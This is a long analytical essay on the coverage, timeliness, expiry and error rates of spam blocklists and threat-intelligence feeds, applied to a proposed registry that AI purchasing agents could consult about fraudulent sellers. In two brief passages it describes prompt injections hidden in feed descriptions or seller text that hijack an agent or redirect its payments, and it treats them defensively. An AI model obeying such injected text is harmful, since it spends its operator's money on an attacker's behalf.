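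The optional fields were mostly empty too. Every STIX 2 indicator had a start date, but only 1.43% had an end date and 2.68% contained the revocation field. About 96% or more had neither, so they formally stay valid for ever. This does little harm for malicious files, which don't become safe with age, but it matters more for domains and internet addresses, which change hands. About 10% of indicators identified their creator. The confidence score isn't among the 18 fields that producers used, although 34% of indicators in the older STIX 1 format had one.

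Sources often recorded the same information in different fields. Jin and colleagues think this is probably because each source has its own web form, with its own options and defaults. If so, an agent registry could get much better data by changing its form. For example, the form could fill in an end date 30 days away unless the reporter chose another. The standard can't force reporters to provide a date, but the registry's server could reject any object without one.

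To assess quality, the researchers checked 672,985 indicators from 2020 to early 2022 against three scanning services. On VirusTotal, 78% were detected by at least one engine. The figure was 97% for links and 78% for files, but 51% for IP addresses and 40% for domains. Some of the undetected domains may have been malicious ones that the engines missed, and others may have stopped being harmful by the time of the check, since the researchers used the latest scan results.

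The results also depended heavily on the scanner. MetaDefender confirmed 68% of the same indicators, while HybridAnalysis confirmed 10%. For links, VirusTotal confirmed 97% and HybridAnalysis 2%. A single accuracy figure for a threat feed therefore partly reflects which service checked it.

Most of the good result for links comes from one producer. PhishTank, a site where people report phishing pages, produced 87% of the links in this test. VirusTotal confirmed 99.8% of them, compared with 78% of the links with no named producer. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that named producers are more accurate, and recommend that producers identify themselves. That may be good advice, but the evidence is thin because PhishTank was practically the only named producer in the comparison. The other, DShield, had 15 internet addresses in the test, and VirusTotal confirmed one.

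Names and links between objects were less reliable than most of the indicators. In 19% of the objects that should have named an attacker, producers entered the name of a malicious program or a technique instead. Around 60% of malicious program names matched nothing in the reference lists, often because producers had their own naming habits and sometimes because they misspelt a name, such as "Wancry" for WannaCry. The 4,042 security company reports used for comparison supported about 90% of the links between indicators and attackers in STIX 1, but only 46% in STIX 2. They supported 5% of the STIX 2 links between indicators and malicious programs. An operator could reasonably treat a listed domain as a warning while ignoring the feed's claim about who was behind it.

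Among STIX 2 indicators with information about the method of attack, 98% gave it only in the free-text description, which conventional software cannot easily turn into a rule. The researchers found these cases with a keyword search, which was 87% accurate when they checked 100 descriptions by hand.

More recent work has focused on scoring such data automatically. Venčkauskas, Jusas and Barisas (2025), in *Quality Dimensions for Automatic Assessment of Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Data*, propose separate scores for the content of a warning and the trustworthiness of its provider. They note that many earlier methods assess a feed by comparing it with others, which doesn't help with a new entry that nobody else has reported. The first warning about the battery seller would be such an entry.

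They also describe a survey of 30 European experts, most of whom wanted to drop completeness from a list of quality criteria because pursuing it could delay a warning. This is a fair reason for some of the empty fields, since a domain name shared today with no other details may prevent more fraud than a full account next week. But it hardly excuses omitting an end date, which takes a few seconds to add.

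### A quick answer or a file of evidence

A mail server queries a DNSBL about one sender at the moment of contact. A STIX feed instead delivers many claims in advance, and the recipient has to remove duplicates, decide which claims to believe and turn them into rules. This work takes skill and time. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier project in which three full-time annotators took five months to label 133 threat reports, or roughly two and a half person-days per report. An ISAC's analysts can do some of this work once for all members, which is a large part of the benefit of joining for a small firm.

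In return, the recipient can make finer decisions. With the full battery record, an operator could refuse the seller if the confidence score was above 90, or hold the payment until after a test if it was 60. It could also search for other domains from the same campaign. A DNSBL can use different reply codes to support rougher distinctions, but it can't show how the maintainer reached its conclusion. A STIX feed also keeps the recipient's dealings private, as a downloaded blocklist does.

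Errors are harder to undo when recipients keep their own copies of a feed. When Spamhaus removes an address, the old answer disappears from receivers' caches within about a minute. A mistaken STIX indicator stops causing harm only after its creator revokes it, the server publishes the revocation, the recipient polls again and the recipient's software deletes the rule. If any step fails, an honest seller could remain blocked at some firms but not others, and would have no single place to find out which.

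Most public STIX data gives recipients little benefit for this extra work. A domain with no end date, confidence score or campaign is a blocklist entry in a more complicated format. Recipients often use it that way, extracting the indicators and loading them into a firewall.

AI agents could change this a little, because they can read the prose descriptions that a firewall can't use. But strangers write those descriptions, and could hide a prompt injection in them to hijack the agent. It would be safer for a separate program, with no power to spend money, to read the full records and give the purchasing agent only a short answer: buy, refuse or ask the operator.

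## What share of hostile actors does a shared list catch?

Mail blocklists have long caught most spam, while threat-intelligence feeds seem to list only a few per cent of other attackers. Part of this difference is real, but part arises because researchers counted messages when they studied spam and attackers when they studied the feeds.

### Mail

*An Empirical Study of Spam Traffic and the Use of DNS Black Lists* (Jung and Sit, 2004) recorded network traffic, looked up the spammers' addresses two months later, and found 80% of them on DNSBLs, according to *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (Ramachandran and Feamster, 2006). The delay makes this figure hard to interpret, because a mail server has to decide at once whether to accept a message, and the lists may have added many of those addresses only after the spam had gone out.

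Ramachandran and Feamster avoided this problem. They used a whole domain as a spam trap and collected over 10 million messages between August 2004 and January 2006. Their server looked up each sender in eight DNSBLs as the message came in. About 80% of the spam came from addresses on at least one list, and more than half came from addresses on two or more. The most inclusive list covered only about half of the spam, so an administrator who wanted the full 80% had to query all eight and accept the mistakes of each.

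In June 2004, the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Blacklists Compared* found a similar gap. Of 26,245 addresses that had connected to the centre, 81% were on at least one public list, but 58% were on the largest. These aren't catch rates, because the centre counted every computer that connected, including honest ones.

How well the lists worked also depended on the spammer's method. Some spammers briefly hijacked huge blocks of internet addresses, sent mail from addresses scattered across them and then withdrew the route. About half of the addresses they used were on none of the eight lists. The lists did much better against computers infected with a worm called Bobax, even though about 65% of these machines contacted the researchers' domain only once. Ramachandran and Feamster explain that the same machines had probably already sent spam to other domains.

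This is good evidence for sharing, because a sender that each victim sees only once may send a lot of spam overall. A single victim also sees only a small share of the infected machines. The researchers had a separate record of 117,268 machines infected with Bobax, and their domain received spam from 4,693 of them, or 4%.

Later results vary widely. Virus Bulletin, which tests spam filters, found in a test from before 2022 that Spamhaus' combined list, ZEN, caught 97.5% of spam. ZEN includes the Policy Blocklist, which lists addresses without requiring evidence of abuse, so a registry that recorded only observed abuse would probably catch a smaller share.

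*Are you using the most effective Spamhaus DNS Blocklist service?* (Miller, 2022) discusses a test in which Spamhaus' older free service caught about 73% of spam and its paid service caught 99.5%. But the paid service was tested together with SpamAssassin, which examines the message itself, so the higher figure doesn't measure the lists alone. In Virus Bulletin's next test, the free service caught only 54%, so a catch rate from one quarter or year is a poor guide to the next.

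The figures for 2026 measure how much mail lists overlap, not how much they catch. Intra2net's *Results for zen.spamhaus.org* (2026) reports that Spamhaus' ZEN list had a 54% overlap with SpamCop and 57% with Mailspike, both separately run, in the spring. Intra2net's *Results for xbl.spamhaus.org* (2026) reports a 43% overlap between Mailspike and Spamhaus' list of hijacked machines. Several maintainers seem to be finding many of the same senders, whereas researchers have found far less overlap among threat-intelligence feeds.

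### Threat feeds

Li and colleagues collected their 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file fingerprints every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. The sources included public blocklists, a paid reputation service, a paid platform that combines over a hundred other sources, and Facebook's ThreatExchange, where hundreds of companies share data. The researchers sorted the address feeds into six categories by what the listed computers had done: scanning for weak machines, guessing passwords, exploiting software flaws, distributing or controlling malware, belonging to a botnet, or sending spam.

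Most entries appeared in only one feed of their category. This was true of over 97% of addresses in the botnet, malware, exploit and spam categories, 88% in password guessing and 73% in scanning. The file feeds overlapped even less. The largest, from Facebook's exchange, had 944,257 fingerprints, and over 99.99% of them were in none of the other seven file feeds. Data from 2016 showed much the same pattern.

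Low overlap suggests, but doesn't prove, that each feed sees only a small part of the hostile activity that exists. For scanning, the researchers could check this more directly using the network telescope at the University of California, San Diego. A network telescope is a large block of mostly unused addresses whose owner records incoming traffic. This one covers over 16 million addresses, or 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact them, and anyone who scans the internet indiscriminately will hit some of them.

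Li and colleagues counted an address as a scanner if it contacted 25 telescope addresses on the same port within five minutes. They found 20,674,149 scanners in the first three months of 2018. All the scan feeds together contained 363,799 of these, or 1.76%. Of the addresses in the feeds, 85% also appeared in the telescope data, so the feeds missed most scanners because they were very small compared with the number of scanners, not because they were full of mistakes.

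The scan feeds in the study did slightly better against the busiest scanners. Together they listed about 10% of those that contacted more than 10,000 telescope addresses in a day. A scanner that picks its targets at random and reaches that many telescope addresses has tried about 2.5 million across the whole internet.

The 1.76% figure may slightly understate the feeds' coverage. An infected home computer counts several times if its provider keeps changing its address, and a maintainer may reasonably leave out scanners that do very little. But scanning is one of the easiest attacker activities to detect. The telescope also misses attackers who choose their targets carefully, and a feed is likely to miss most of them too.

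Expensive feeds might do better. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) examined two of the market-leading vendors and compared them with four large open feeds. Such vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and their contracts normally keep researchers out. The team got access because one of the researchers worked as an intern at a company that subscribed to both.

The two vendors' data covered the same subjects, but in the second half of 2018 they had only 44 indicators in common, 13.0% of one vendor's indicators and 1.3% of the other's. The four open feeds had 187,996 indicators in a single month, but these included under 1% of either vendor's indicators. The researchers found this little overlap even though they tried to find as much as possible by treating indicators as valid for 360 days and choosing open feeds that they expected to share data with other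 sources.

To test whether the overlap was low because the vendors were watching different attackers, Bouwman and colleagues matched the names the vendors used for hacking groups and found 22 groups that both claimed to track. Even for these groups, the average overlap from 2013 to 2018 was 2.5% for file fingerprints, 2.8% for internet addresses and 4.0% for domains. The highest overlap for any group was 21%, for its internet addresses.

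They also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. One, who led a bank's threat-intelligence team, had separately asked four vendors about an advanced attacker the bank was facing. One vendor had nothing, and another had a theory that was completely wrong, according to the bank's own observations. The other two were right, and after repeating the exercise a few times, the bank chose to work with them. This is one anecdote, but few customers seem to have tested their vendors even this much.

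Most of the people interviewed worried little about what their feeds missed. They preferred small, carefully selected feeds that wasted less of their analysts' time. This makes sense for a busy team, because an analyst has to deal with every false alarm but may never find out about a missed attack. The maintainer of an agent registry would probably face the same imbalance, with honest sellers complaining about wrong entries and hardly anyone complaining about missing ones.

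### From overlap to coverage

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more. If 5% of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 5% of all the fish. The same reasoning works for two lists of hostile parties.

Suppose one registry lists 10,000 hostile sellers, another lists 8,000, and 200 are on both. The first registry has 200 of the second's 8,000 entries, or 2.5%. If the second registry's entries are a fair sample of all hostile sellers, the first has about 2.5% of those too, which makes the total 10,000/0.025, or 400,000. In general, if the lists have A and B entries and share m, the estimated total is

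N = A × B / m.

The two registries together list 17,800 different sellers (10,000 + 8,000 − 200), or about 4.5% of the total. Even ten independent lists that each covered 2.5% would together cover only about 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

The same calculation for the two vendors suggests that the larger feed covered about 13% of the relevant indicators and the smaller one about 1.3%. These figures are rough because only 44 indicators appeared in both feeds. They also assume that being on one list makes a party neither more nor less likely to be on the other, which is rarely true.

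The method overestimates coverage if both lists tend to catch the same parties. Suppose the market has 1,000 very active hostile sellers, and each registry independently catches 40% of them. Then 160 of them appear on both lists, and only 40 of the 200 shared entries come from the rest of the market, where the first registry has 9,600 entries and the second has 7,600. The estimate for the rest is 9,600 × 7,600/40, or about 1.8 million hostile sellers. The registries' true joint coverage is therefore about 1%, not the 4.5% estimated from their total overlap.

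Something like this happened with the scan feeds. Li and colleagues compared each of the nine feeds with each of the others, and in 29 of the 72 comparisons, over 10% of one feed's addresses were also in the other. By the fish-counting method, several feeds should each have covered over 10% of all scanners, but the telescope showed that all nine together covered less than 2%. The feeds probably overlapped so much because they were catching the same busy scanners.

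Copying has the same effect, and so does running similar decoys in similar places. In the password-guessing category, 93% of a small feed called Dangerrulez Brute was also in a much larger one, Badips SSH. Unless many entries in the category were wrong, the larger feed covered at most 71% of all password guessers, rather than the 93% that this overlap would suggest. It had 542,167 of the 760,263 addresses in the category's nine feeds. Two of the open feeds that Bouwman and colleagues examined also shared about 80% of their entries, but that overlap is little guide to how many attackers either of them missed.

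**If the registries watch different markets**, the method underestimates coverage. If one watches battery sellers and the other software sellers, their lists will barely overlap, even if each has caught nearly every cheat in its own market. In the most extreme case, the 17,800 sellers on the two lists are the only hostile sellers, and joint coverage is 100%.

Threat feeds overlap little partly because they track different threats. Li and colleagues included one feed that tracked the malicious program Emotet and another that tracked Zeus, and there is no reason to expect the two to list the same files. They also cite Thomas, Amira and colleagues (2016), who collected records of abuse from six Google services and found little in common between them. If attackers differ this much between services run by one company, low overlap between unrelated companies is not surprising.

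False entries and changes of name reduce the overlap too. Suppose 20% of the sellers on each registry are innocent, and no innocent seller is on both. The lists then have 8,000 and 6,400 correct entries, and the estimated total falls from 400,000 to 256,000. If the battery seller uses ten domains, each registry might list a different one, and comparing domains would show no match even though both registries had caught the seller.

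So the 4.5% could be several times too high or too low, and overlap alone can't show which. The telescope is better evidence, and it shows that coverage of scanning was even worse than the overlap suggested. No comparable check exists for the hacking groups that the expensive vendors track. Still, the vendors reported mostly different indicators for the same 22 groups, so it seems unlikely that either had found most of what those groups used.

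The maintainers of agent registries could improve on this fairly cheaply by running a few hundred hidden test frauds a year, with the cooperation of some marketplaces, and counting how many end up on each list. That would measure coverage directly, at least for frauds that resemble the tests.

### Prolific cheats and selective ones

The mail lists' 80% and the scan feeds' 1.76% are less contradictory than they look, because the two studies counted different things. Ramachandran and Feamster counted messages, while Li and colleagues counted each scanner once. In the mail figure, a machine that sent 1,000 messages therefore weighed 1,000 times as much as a machine that sent one.

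For example, suppose a market has 1,000 hostile sellers. Ten of them cheat 1,000 buyers each, and the other 990 cheat one buyer each. A registry that lists only the ten prolific sellers covers 1% of hostile sellers but 91% of frauds (10,000 out of 10,990). Suppose also that each of the prolific sellers' frauds costs the buyer $4, as with the poor battery, while the 990 selective sellers choose their victims carefully and take $1,000 from each. The prolific sellers cause $40,000 of losses and the selective ones $990,000, so the registry covers about 4% of losses. An operator who sees only the 91% figure will badly overrate the registry.

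Lists are more likely to catch prolific attackers, who risk more reports from victims and more encounters with decoys. If a maintainer runs 50 decoys in a market of 100,000 purchasing agents, a seller that approaches k agents at random has a chance of about 1 − 0.9995ᵏ of meeting at least one decoy. That chance is 92% for a seller that approaches 5,000 agents, 22% for 500, and 0.25% for five. A seller that studies its victims first may never meet a decoy, because a decoy has no history of large purchases to attract it.

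The mail results fit this pattern. In the test where ZEN caught 97.5% of all spam, Virus Bulletin found that it caught 58% of emails with malicious content and 28% of phishing emails. Selectivity probably explains only part of this. Some of the missed emails may have come from hijacked accounts at honest providers, which a maintainer can hardly list. Malicious and phishing emails can do the most damage, and the overall rate of 97.5% doesn't show how many of them got through.

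Specialised groups can find some of what general lists miss. Li and colleagues noticed that much of the data from Facebook's exchange appeared there before it reached the telescope or VirusTotal, and they suggest that some attacks specifically target Facebook and its partners. Bouwman and Le Pochat found in *Helping hands* that existing systems had already detected 58.4% of the domains on a volunteer community's blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. For purchasing agents, a registry run by battery buyers might therefore catch a battery fraud that a general registry would miss, though it would still need several victims, or one willing to report.

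The most important question for the agent itself is how much to infer when a seller is not on the list. Suppose 1% of sellers are hostile and the registry has no false positives. If the registry covers 80% of hostile sellers, the chance that an unlisted seller is hostile falls from 1% to 0.2%. If it covers 5%, the chance falls only to 0.95%. If the seller has prepared a fraud for this one buyer, nobody else has met it under that name, so coverage is practically zero and the agent learns nothing from the lookup.

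A clean result could even do harm if the agent skips other checks because of it. The registry should therefore return "no record", never "safe", and the operator should match the agent's other precautions to the possible loss. A lookup may be enough for a $10 battery, because the likely cheats are those who sell to thousands of buyers. On a $50,000 order, a careful cheat has good reason to target one firm, so the agent should hold the payment until someone has tested the goods, even if no registry lists the seller.

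## How quickly do listings appear, and when should they expire?

An entry can appear too late, after the attacker has done most of the damage, or stay listed too long, after the attacker has left. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which only 52% of respondents were satisfied with how promptly their threat intelligence arrived, and 46% were unhappy that suppliers left expired indicators in place.

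### What a late listing can still prevent

Suppose hostile campaigns last for an average time L and do harm at a steady rate while they last. Suppose also that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, which means that a campaign is equally likely to end in any given hour, however long it has already run. The chance that a campaign is still going after a delay d is then e^(−d/L). Those still going have another L ahead of them on average, so the share of all harm that comes after the delay is

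e^(−d/L) × L / L = e^(−d/L).

A listing that appears after d can prevent at most this share. It prevents less if some agents don't check the list or if the maintainer misses some campaigns entirely.

| Delay before listing | Campaigns average 6 hours | Campaigns average 24 hours | Campaigns average 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 72% | 92% | 99.7% |
| 9 hours | 22% | 69% | 99% |
| 48 hours | 0.03% | 14% | 94% |
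| 9 days | almost 0% | 0.01% | 74% |

How much a listing delay matters depends on how long the campaign lasts. A two-day delay makes a list nearly useless against day-long campaigns but hardly matters against month-long ones.

In the battery fraud, the seller's domain had been active for 29 days, since 2 November, when the firm tested its battery on 1 December. If such sellers last 60 days on average, listing the seller that day could still prevent 62% of the harm, but if they average a week, it could prevent under 2%. Faster software would save little time, because almost all of the 29 days passed before anyone tested a battery. A maintainer could save far more by having decoy agents buy batteries and test them on arrival.

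### Scanners and software flaws

Li and colleagues compared when feeds listed scanning addresses with when their own network telescope first detected them. The telescope should detect an indiscriminate scanner soon after it starts. The median delay was one to three days for most feeds and almost nine days for one. A three-day delay would leave 90% of the harm preventable if scanners kept their addresses for a month on average, but only 5% if they kept them for a day.

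These medians also cover only the scanners that the feeds listed, which were under 2% of those the telescope detected. Latency figures nearly always leave out whatever was never listed, so a feed could improve its median by dropping every entry that took more than a day to confirm, even though its users would be worse off.

Every scan feed in the comparison listed over 2% of its addresses before the telescope detected them, and two listed over 10% first. Larger feeds weren't reliably faster. Delays varied much more among feeds of file fingerprints. Three had a median delay of zero days after a file's first appearance on VirusTotal, but another listed at least a quarter of its files 1,680 or more days late. For spam, Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala, who found that 20% of spammers were still unlisted after 30 days.

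Delays can be measured from a clearer starting date for software flaws, because each flaw's official record has a publication date. Kodituwakku and colleagues collected the internet addresses and domains that 16 suppliers linked to attacks on six critical flaws from 2023. The first of these appeared two days after the official record was published for two of the flaws, and 3, 8, 12 and 30 days after for the others.

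The 30-day case was MOVEit, a program for transferring files. The first batch contained 44% of the 149 addresses that the suppliers eventually published. Five days later they had published 98%, and the last few took another 24 days. Kodituwakku and colleagues compare this pattern to an epidemic, with a slow start, a surge and a long tail. The comparison seems loose for the six flaws as a group, because for three of them over two-thirds of the indicators came in the first batch. The percentages count only addresses that the suppliers eventually published, so they leave out any that no supplier found.

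*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) dates the first MOVEit attacks to six days before the official record, so the suppliers' first addresses came about five weeks after the attacks began. But MOVEit's maker had published an advisory four days after the attacks began, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had followed a week later. Companies that acted on the maker's advisory had less need of the addresses. Similarly, if a trick depends on a flaw in an AI agent's software, warning operators about the flaw will probably help sooner than listing everyone who exploits it.

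People also sometimes post warnings on social media before feeds include them. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects these posts. Over 31 days, the system had 1,126 indicators in common with six public feeds and found 18.7% of them first. This makes it a useful supplement, though the feeds were at least as quick with the rest.

### Phishing sites

Phishing sites, such as copies of a bank's login page, are the hardest test of a list's speed because they close so quickly. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (Sheng, Wardman and colleagues, 2009) tested eight browser toolbars on 191 sites that were less than half an hour old. Most toolbars caught under 20% of the sites at first. Twelve hours later, the lists included 47% to 83% of them, but 63% of the campaigns had lasted less than two hours.

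By 2020, lists were adding reported sites much faster. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) put 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal phishing pages online over nine months and reported them. Google's list, which Chrome, Safari and Firefox use, took 56 minutes on average to include the simplest pages, and Microsoft's took about 2 hours 47 minutes. Google took almost three hours to list pages that visitors reached through a link shortener. No list included the pages that appeared only after a visitor moved the mouse or clicked on a notification.

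The same researchers also compared two ways of reporting pages to Google. When reports contained only a web address, Google listed 20% of the pages, in a median time of 38 minutes. When a browser tool sent evidence along with the address, Google listed 91%, in a median time of over ten hours. Despite its longer median, the second method had produced as many listings as the first within five hours and over four times as many within a day. An agent registry should therefore ask for evidence, such as a copy of the page the agent read. It should also publish the share of reported sellers it has listed after an hour, a day and a week, not just a median time.

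The newest large timing study, *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), is much less encouraging. It followed 286,237 phishing addresses for five months, checking them every half hour. The addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that collects reports. The sites stayed up for a median of 5.5 hours and an average of 54 hours after APWG listed them. Google listed 18% of them, after a median of 5.8 hours and an average of 108.7 hours, and 84% of its listings came after the site was down. The other 16% were more useful because the sites stayed up for another week on average.

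Some of these figures are inconsistent. Lee and colleagues give average lifetimes of 56 hours for the sites Google listed and 36 hours for the rest. Since Google listed 18% of the sites, the overall average should be about 40 hours, not 54. The general finding is probably sound, but the exact numbers are less certain.

Google took about an hour in one study and days in the other, probably because Oest and his co-authors reported their pages directly to Google. Lee and colleagues point out that Google isn't a member of APWG, so it had to find the sites in their study itself. Finding an attack seems to take much longer than checking it, so a registry would gain more from getting reports early than from processing them faster.

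Lists can also add the same domain months or years apart. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that one open list added phishing domains a median of 64 days after APWG did, and another a median of 931 days after. Listings this late can hardly protect anyone from phishing sites that close within hours.

The evidence from 2026 on scams other than password theft is worse. *ReDence* (2026) describes a system that finds scam sites, which the researchers then reported to the companies behind four browser protection tools. The tools covered 15% to 20% of the sites before the reports and 31% to 46% afterwards. Some of the increase may have come from the companies' own discoveries. Google's tool detected 44% of the sites that steal login details but only 8% of the other scams. The battery seller, which takes payment for real but poor goods, is more like the other scams.

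### Harm is not even

The delay formula assumes that harm accrues evenly, and *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to test this. Many phishing pages load pictures from the website of the company they imitate, so the company can see when victims open the pages. A year of this data from one financial company included 4.8 million visits by known customers. The average attack lasted 21 hours from first victim to last and was first detected almost nine hours after the first victim.

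With L at 21 hours and d at 8.7, the formula gives 66% of the harm as still preventable. But only about 37% of the customers whose accounts were later misused visited the phishing sites after detection, presumably because the attacker sent most of the emails at the start and people open emails soon after they arrive. Not all of those later victims could have been protected, because browser warnings took time to spread. Two hours after detection, attacks were still 44% as effective as they had been before it.

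A late listing can still prevent much of the harm if a few campaigns last very long. The site lifetimes that Lee and colleagues measured averaged 54 hours, but the median was 5.5 hours. It would have been 37 hours if the lifetimes were exponential. Most sites closed quickly, while a few lasted for weeks. As a rough model of this pattern, suppose 90% of campaigns last 6 hours on average and the other 10% last 486 hours on average. The overall average is again 54 hours, and the median is about five. A listing after 48 hours would come too late for 91% of these campaigns but could still prevent 82% of the harm, if every campaign did the same harm per hour.

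*Sunrise to Sunset* found that the largest 10% of phishing attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and that some campaigns lasted as long as nine months. A maintainer therefore shouldn't abandon a report just because it is two days old.

A late warning may also help people who have already dealt with the attacker. Fraudulent transactions came an average of 5.2 days after the victim's visit, which left time to secure many of the accounts. Similarly, an operator could use the registry after a deal as well as before it. If it keeps a record of its agents' purchases, it could search that record whenever the registry adds a seller, then cancel an order or dispute a payment.

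### How long to keep an entry

An entry for an internet address or domain can be right when the maintainer adds it and wrong a month later, because internet providers give addresses to new customers, owners clean infected machines, and domain registrations lapse. The longer an entry stays valid, the more time it has to become outdated.

Maintainers disagree on how long to keep a listing. Among the feeds that Li and colleagues followed, one kept each scanning address for 90 days and another kept ransomware addresses for 30. Four feeds from one paid service removed over 85% of their entries within ten days, while a feed of servers that controlled the Feodo malware kept over 99% of its entries throughout the study, which lasted almost eight months. Users of event feeds, which supply only new discoveries, chose for themselves how long to keep each entry.

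The cost of a long period can be calculated. Suppose a maintainer adds addresses at a steady rate and keeps each for V days, while hostile use continues for an average of H days after listing, again with exponential lengths. The share of entries on the list that are still hostile is then

(H/V) × (1 − e^(−V/H)).

If H is five days, 17% of the list is still hostile when entries expire after 30 days, and 6% when they expire after 90. Expiry after three days raises the share to 75%, but 55% of the remaining hostile activity happens after the entry has expired.

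Renewing a listing after each new detection avoids much of this trade-off, because persistent attackers stay listed while the others drop off. Some feeds in the study by Li and colleagues extended an entry's expiry date when they detected the address misbehaving again. Spamhaus does much the same by removing most suspicious senders three days after the last detection.

Expiring a listing when reports stop works only if someone keeps monitoring the seller. Once purchasing agents refuse to deal with a listed seller, it can no longer cheat them, so reports stop even if the seller hasn't reformed. Spam traps avoid this problem because they keep accepting mail from listed senders. A registry's decoy buyers would likewise have to keep buying from listed sellers, at least occasionally.

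Most old phishing entries are for sites that no longer attack anyone. According to *INFERMAL* (2025), attacks typically end within a day of the listing. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that nearly all of 50 websites taken at random from old collections of scam and spam messages are now benign. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason not to load an old archive into a blocklist. An entry for an abandoned site does little harm until somebody else takes over the address and inherits the listing.

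Removing an entry as soon as its site goes down would also be risky, because about 3% of the sites that Lee and colleagues followed came back after failing three checks in a row. Browser list operators seem to be cautious about this. After Oest and colleagues took down their imitation pages, the earliest removal from any list came 29 days after the original report.

File fingerprints are different because a malicious file never becomes harmless. All eight file feeds in the study by Li and colleagues added fingerprints and never removed any. An entry can become useless if the attacker changes the file and stops using the old version, but keeping it only takes up some storage. If the maintainer lists a harmless file by mistake, the error remains until someone withdraws the entry.

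Some internet addresses stay dangerous longer than others. When Li and colleagues compared their feeds with data from about two years earlier, three of the malware feeds shared over 40% of their entries with the older data, while all but one of the botnet feeds shared none. The malware feeds may have tracked long-lived servers or simply failed to remove dead ones, and we can't tell which from the comparison. Either way, a single validity period for every kind of threat would be a poor choice.

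### Names, payment addresses and wording

No one seems to have published measurements of how long AI agents keep their names or payment addresses. When a listing should expire depends largely on whether an innocent party could later acquire the same name or address.

**An agent's name** can pass to someone else, as an internet address can, if the name is a web domain and its registration lapses. The registry could store the domain's registration date with the entry and suspend the entry if a later check shows a newer date. If an identity registry issues the names itself, it can promise never to reissue one. Even if the name never changes hands, the entry can become outdated, because the operator may replace the model behind the name or repair a hijacked agent. An entry for a hijacked agent should therefore expire fairly soon after the last sign of trouble, as on Spamhaus' list of hijacked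 machines. An entry for a seller that deliberately cheated could reasonably last longer.

**A payment address** may identify a fraudster only briefly or for a long time. A fraudster can borrow or hijack an innocent person's bank account, so a listing may need to end once the bank returns control to its owner. A cryptocurrency wallet is more like a file fingerprint. Its address comes from a secret key, which the owner could sell or lose, but the chance that a stranger will generate the same address is negligible. A long validity period therefore makes sense for wallets that belong to one fraudster, but not for those that an exchange uses for many customers.

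**The wording** of a prompt injection is also much like a malicious file, because text written to make an agent send its money elsewhere stays hostile wherever it appears, except when someone quotes it, for instance in a security article. The text may stop working when operators switch to models that ignore it, so the entry should record which models it worked on. The wording of the battery seller's listing is a much worse indicator, because the seller probably copied it from an honest shop.

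A rule that describes a whole campaign can outlast any one address. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from a single phishing link and writes rules to match other sites in the same campaign. The rules found 77,391 addresses that were missing from the original data, and 80.5% of these were later flagged by at least one scanning engine on VirusTotal. None of the rules matched a top-ranking website, which is good evidence that they spare famous sites, but not that they spare small, honest shops that share a hosting company or page template with the phishing sites. A rule needs a review date because, unlike a fingerprint, it can match new, innocent sites for as long as it is in force.

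The battery seller's entry should therefore have several end dates. The domain might come off the list 30 days after the last confirmed fraud, or sooner if its registration changes. The seller's private wallet could stay listed until someone shows that listing it was a mistake, and the link to the wider campaign could come up for review every few months.

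## How often do lists hit the innocent, and what does an error cost?

An entry with a sensible end date can still be wrong from the day the maintainer adds it. Nobody has ground truth, meaning a complete and reliable record of who is hostile, so researchers count the entries that cannot be right. This gives them a minimum number of errors.

### Entries that cannot be right

Li and colleagues applied this method to their 47 feeds of internet addresses. They began with unroutable addresses, which no network was using on the public internet in the week before they appeared in a feed. An attacker can forge such an address as the source of a message, but can't use it to guess passwords, because the replies would never arrive. They found at least one unroutable address in 33 feeds, and in 13 feeds these addresses made up over 1% of new entries.

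The highest figure, 78.7% for a paid spam feed, probably reflects a deliberate choice, since some spam lists include address ranges that criminals control but aren't currently using. The 12 feeds with reserved addresses are harder to excuse, because those addresses should never appear on a public network and a simple automatic check would have removed them.

The researchers also collected the addresses of about 12,000 websites that stayed among the 25,000 most popular for eight months. They found some of these addresses in 21 feeds, including those of GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. A company that blocked every entry in such a feed would cut its staff off from services they use daily.

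Some feeds also listed addresses belonging to content delivery networks, which deliver many unrelated websites from the same addresses. Most feeds had no such entries, but one paid malware feed had 3,489. Criminals may well have used those addresses, but blocking them would block innocent sites too.

Impossible and unusable entries together make up at most 1.9% of that malware feed, but a feed could pass all these tests and still consist mainly of small, legitimate websites that nobody checked.

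File feeds had a similar problem on a smaller scale. They included fingerprints of Microsoft Office programs and the Windows calculator, but known harmless software made up under 1% of every feed. About half of the files in a sample from the largest feed were not flagged by any antivirus engine on VirusTotal. Li and colleagues don't count these as errors, since many may have been attacks aimed at Facebook, which the engines' makers had little reason to know about.

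### Errors that people complain about

*Indicator of Benignity* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on ordinary errors. It examines 123,491 complaints from 2019 to 2024 in which customers of a large security vendor said a domain had been wrongly blocked. The vendor's researchers investigated every complaint and accepted over 98%.

Four lists of popular websites together covered at most about 38% of the domains in these complaints, so a floor based on popular sites would have missed most of the errors. The vendor had already used similar lists to remove popular sites before its customers saw the results, so an unfiltered blocklist would probably contain more errors of the obvious kind.

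An accepted complaint doesn't always mean the original listing was wrong. Many accepted complaints were about small-business websites that had been hijacked when they were listed and had since been cleaned.

Complaints also arrive slowly. Customers made about 23% of them within 30 days of the listing and half within 120 days. A registry that measured its accuracy by counting complaints for a month would miss most of them.

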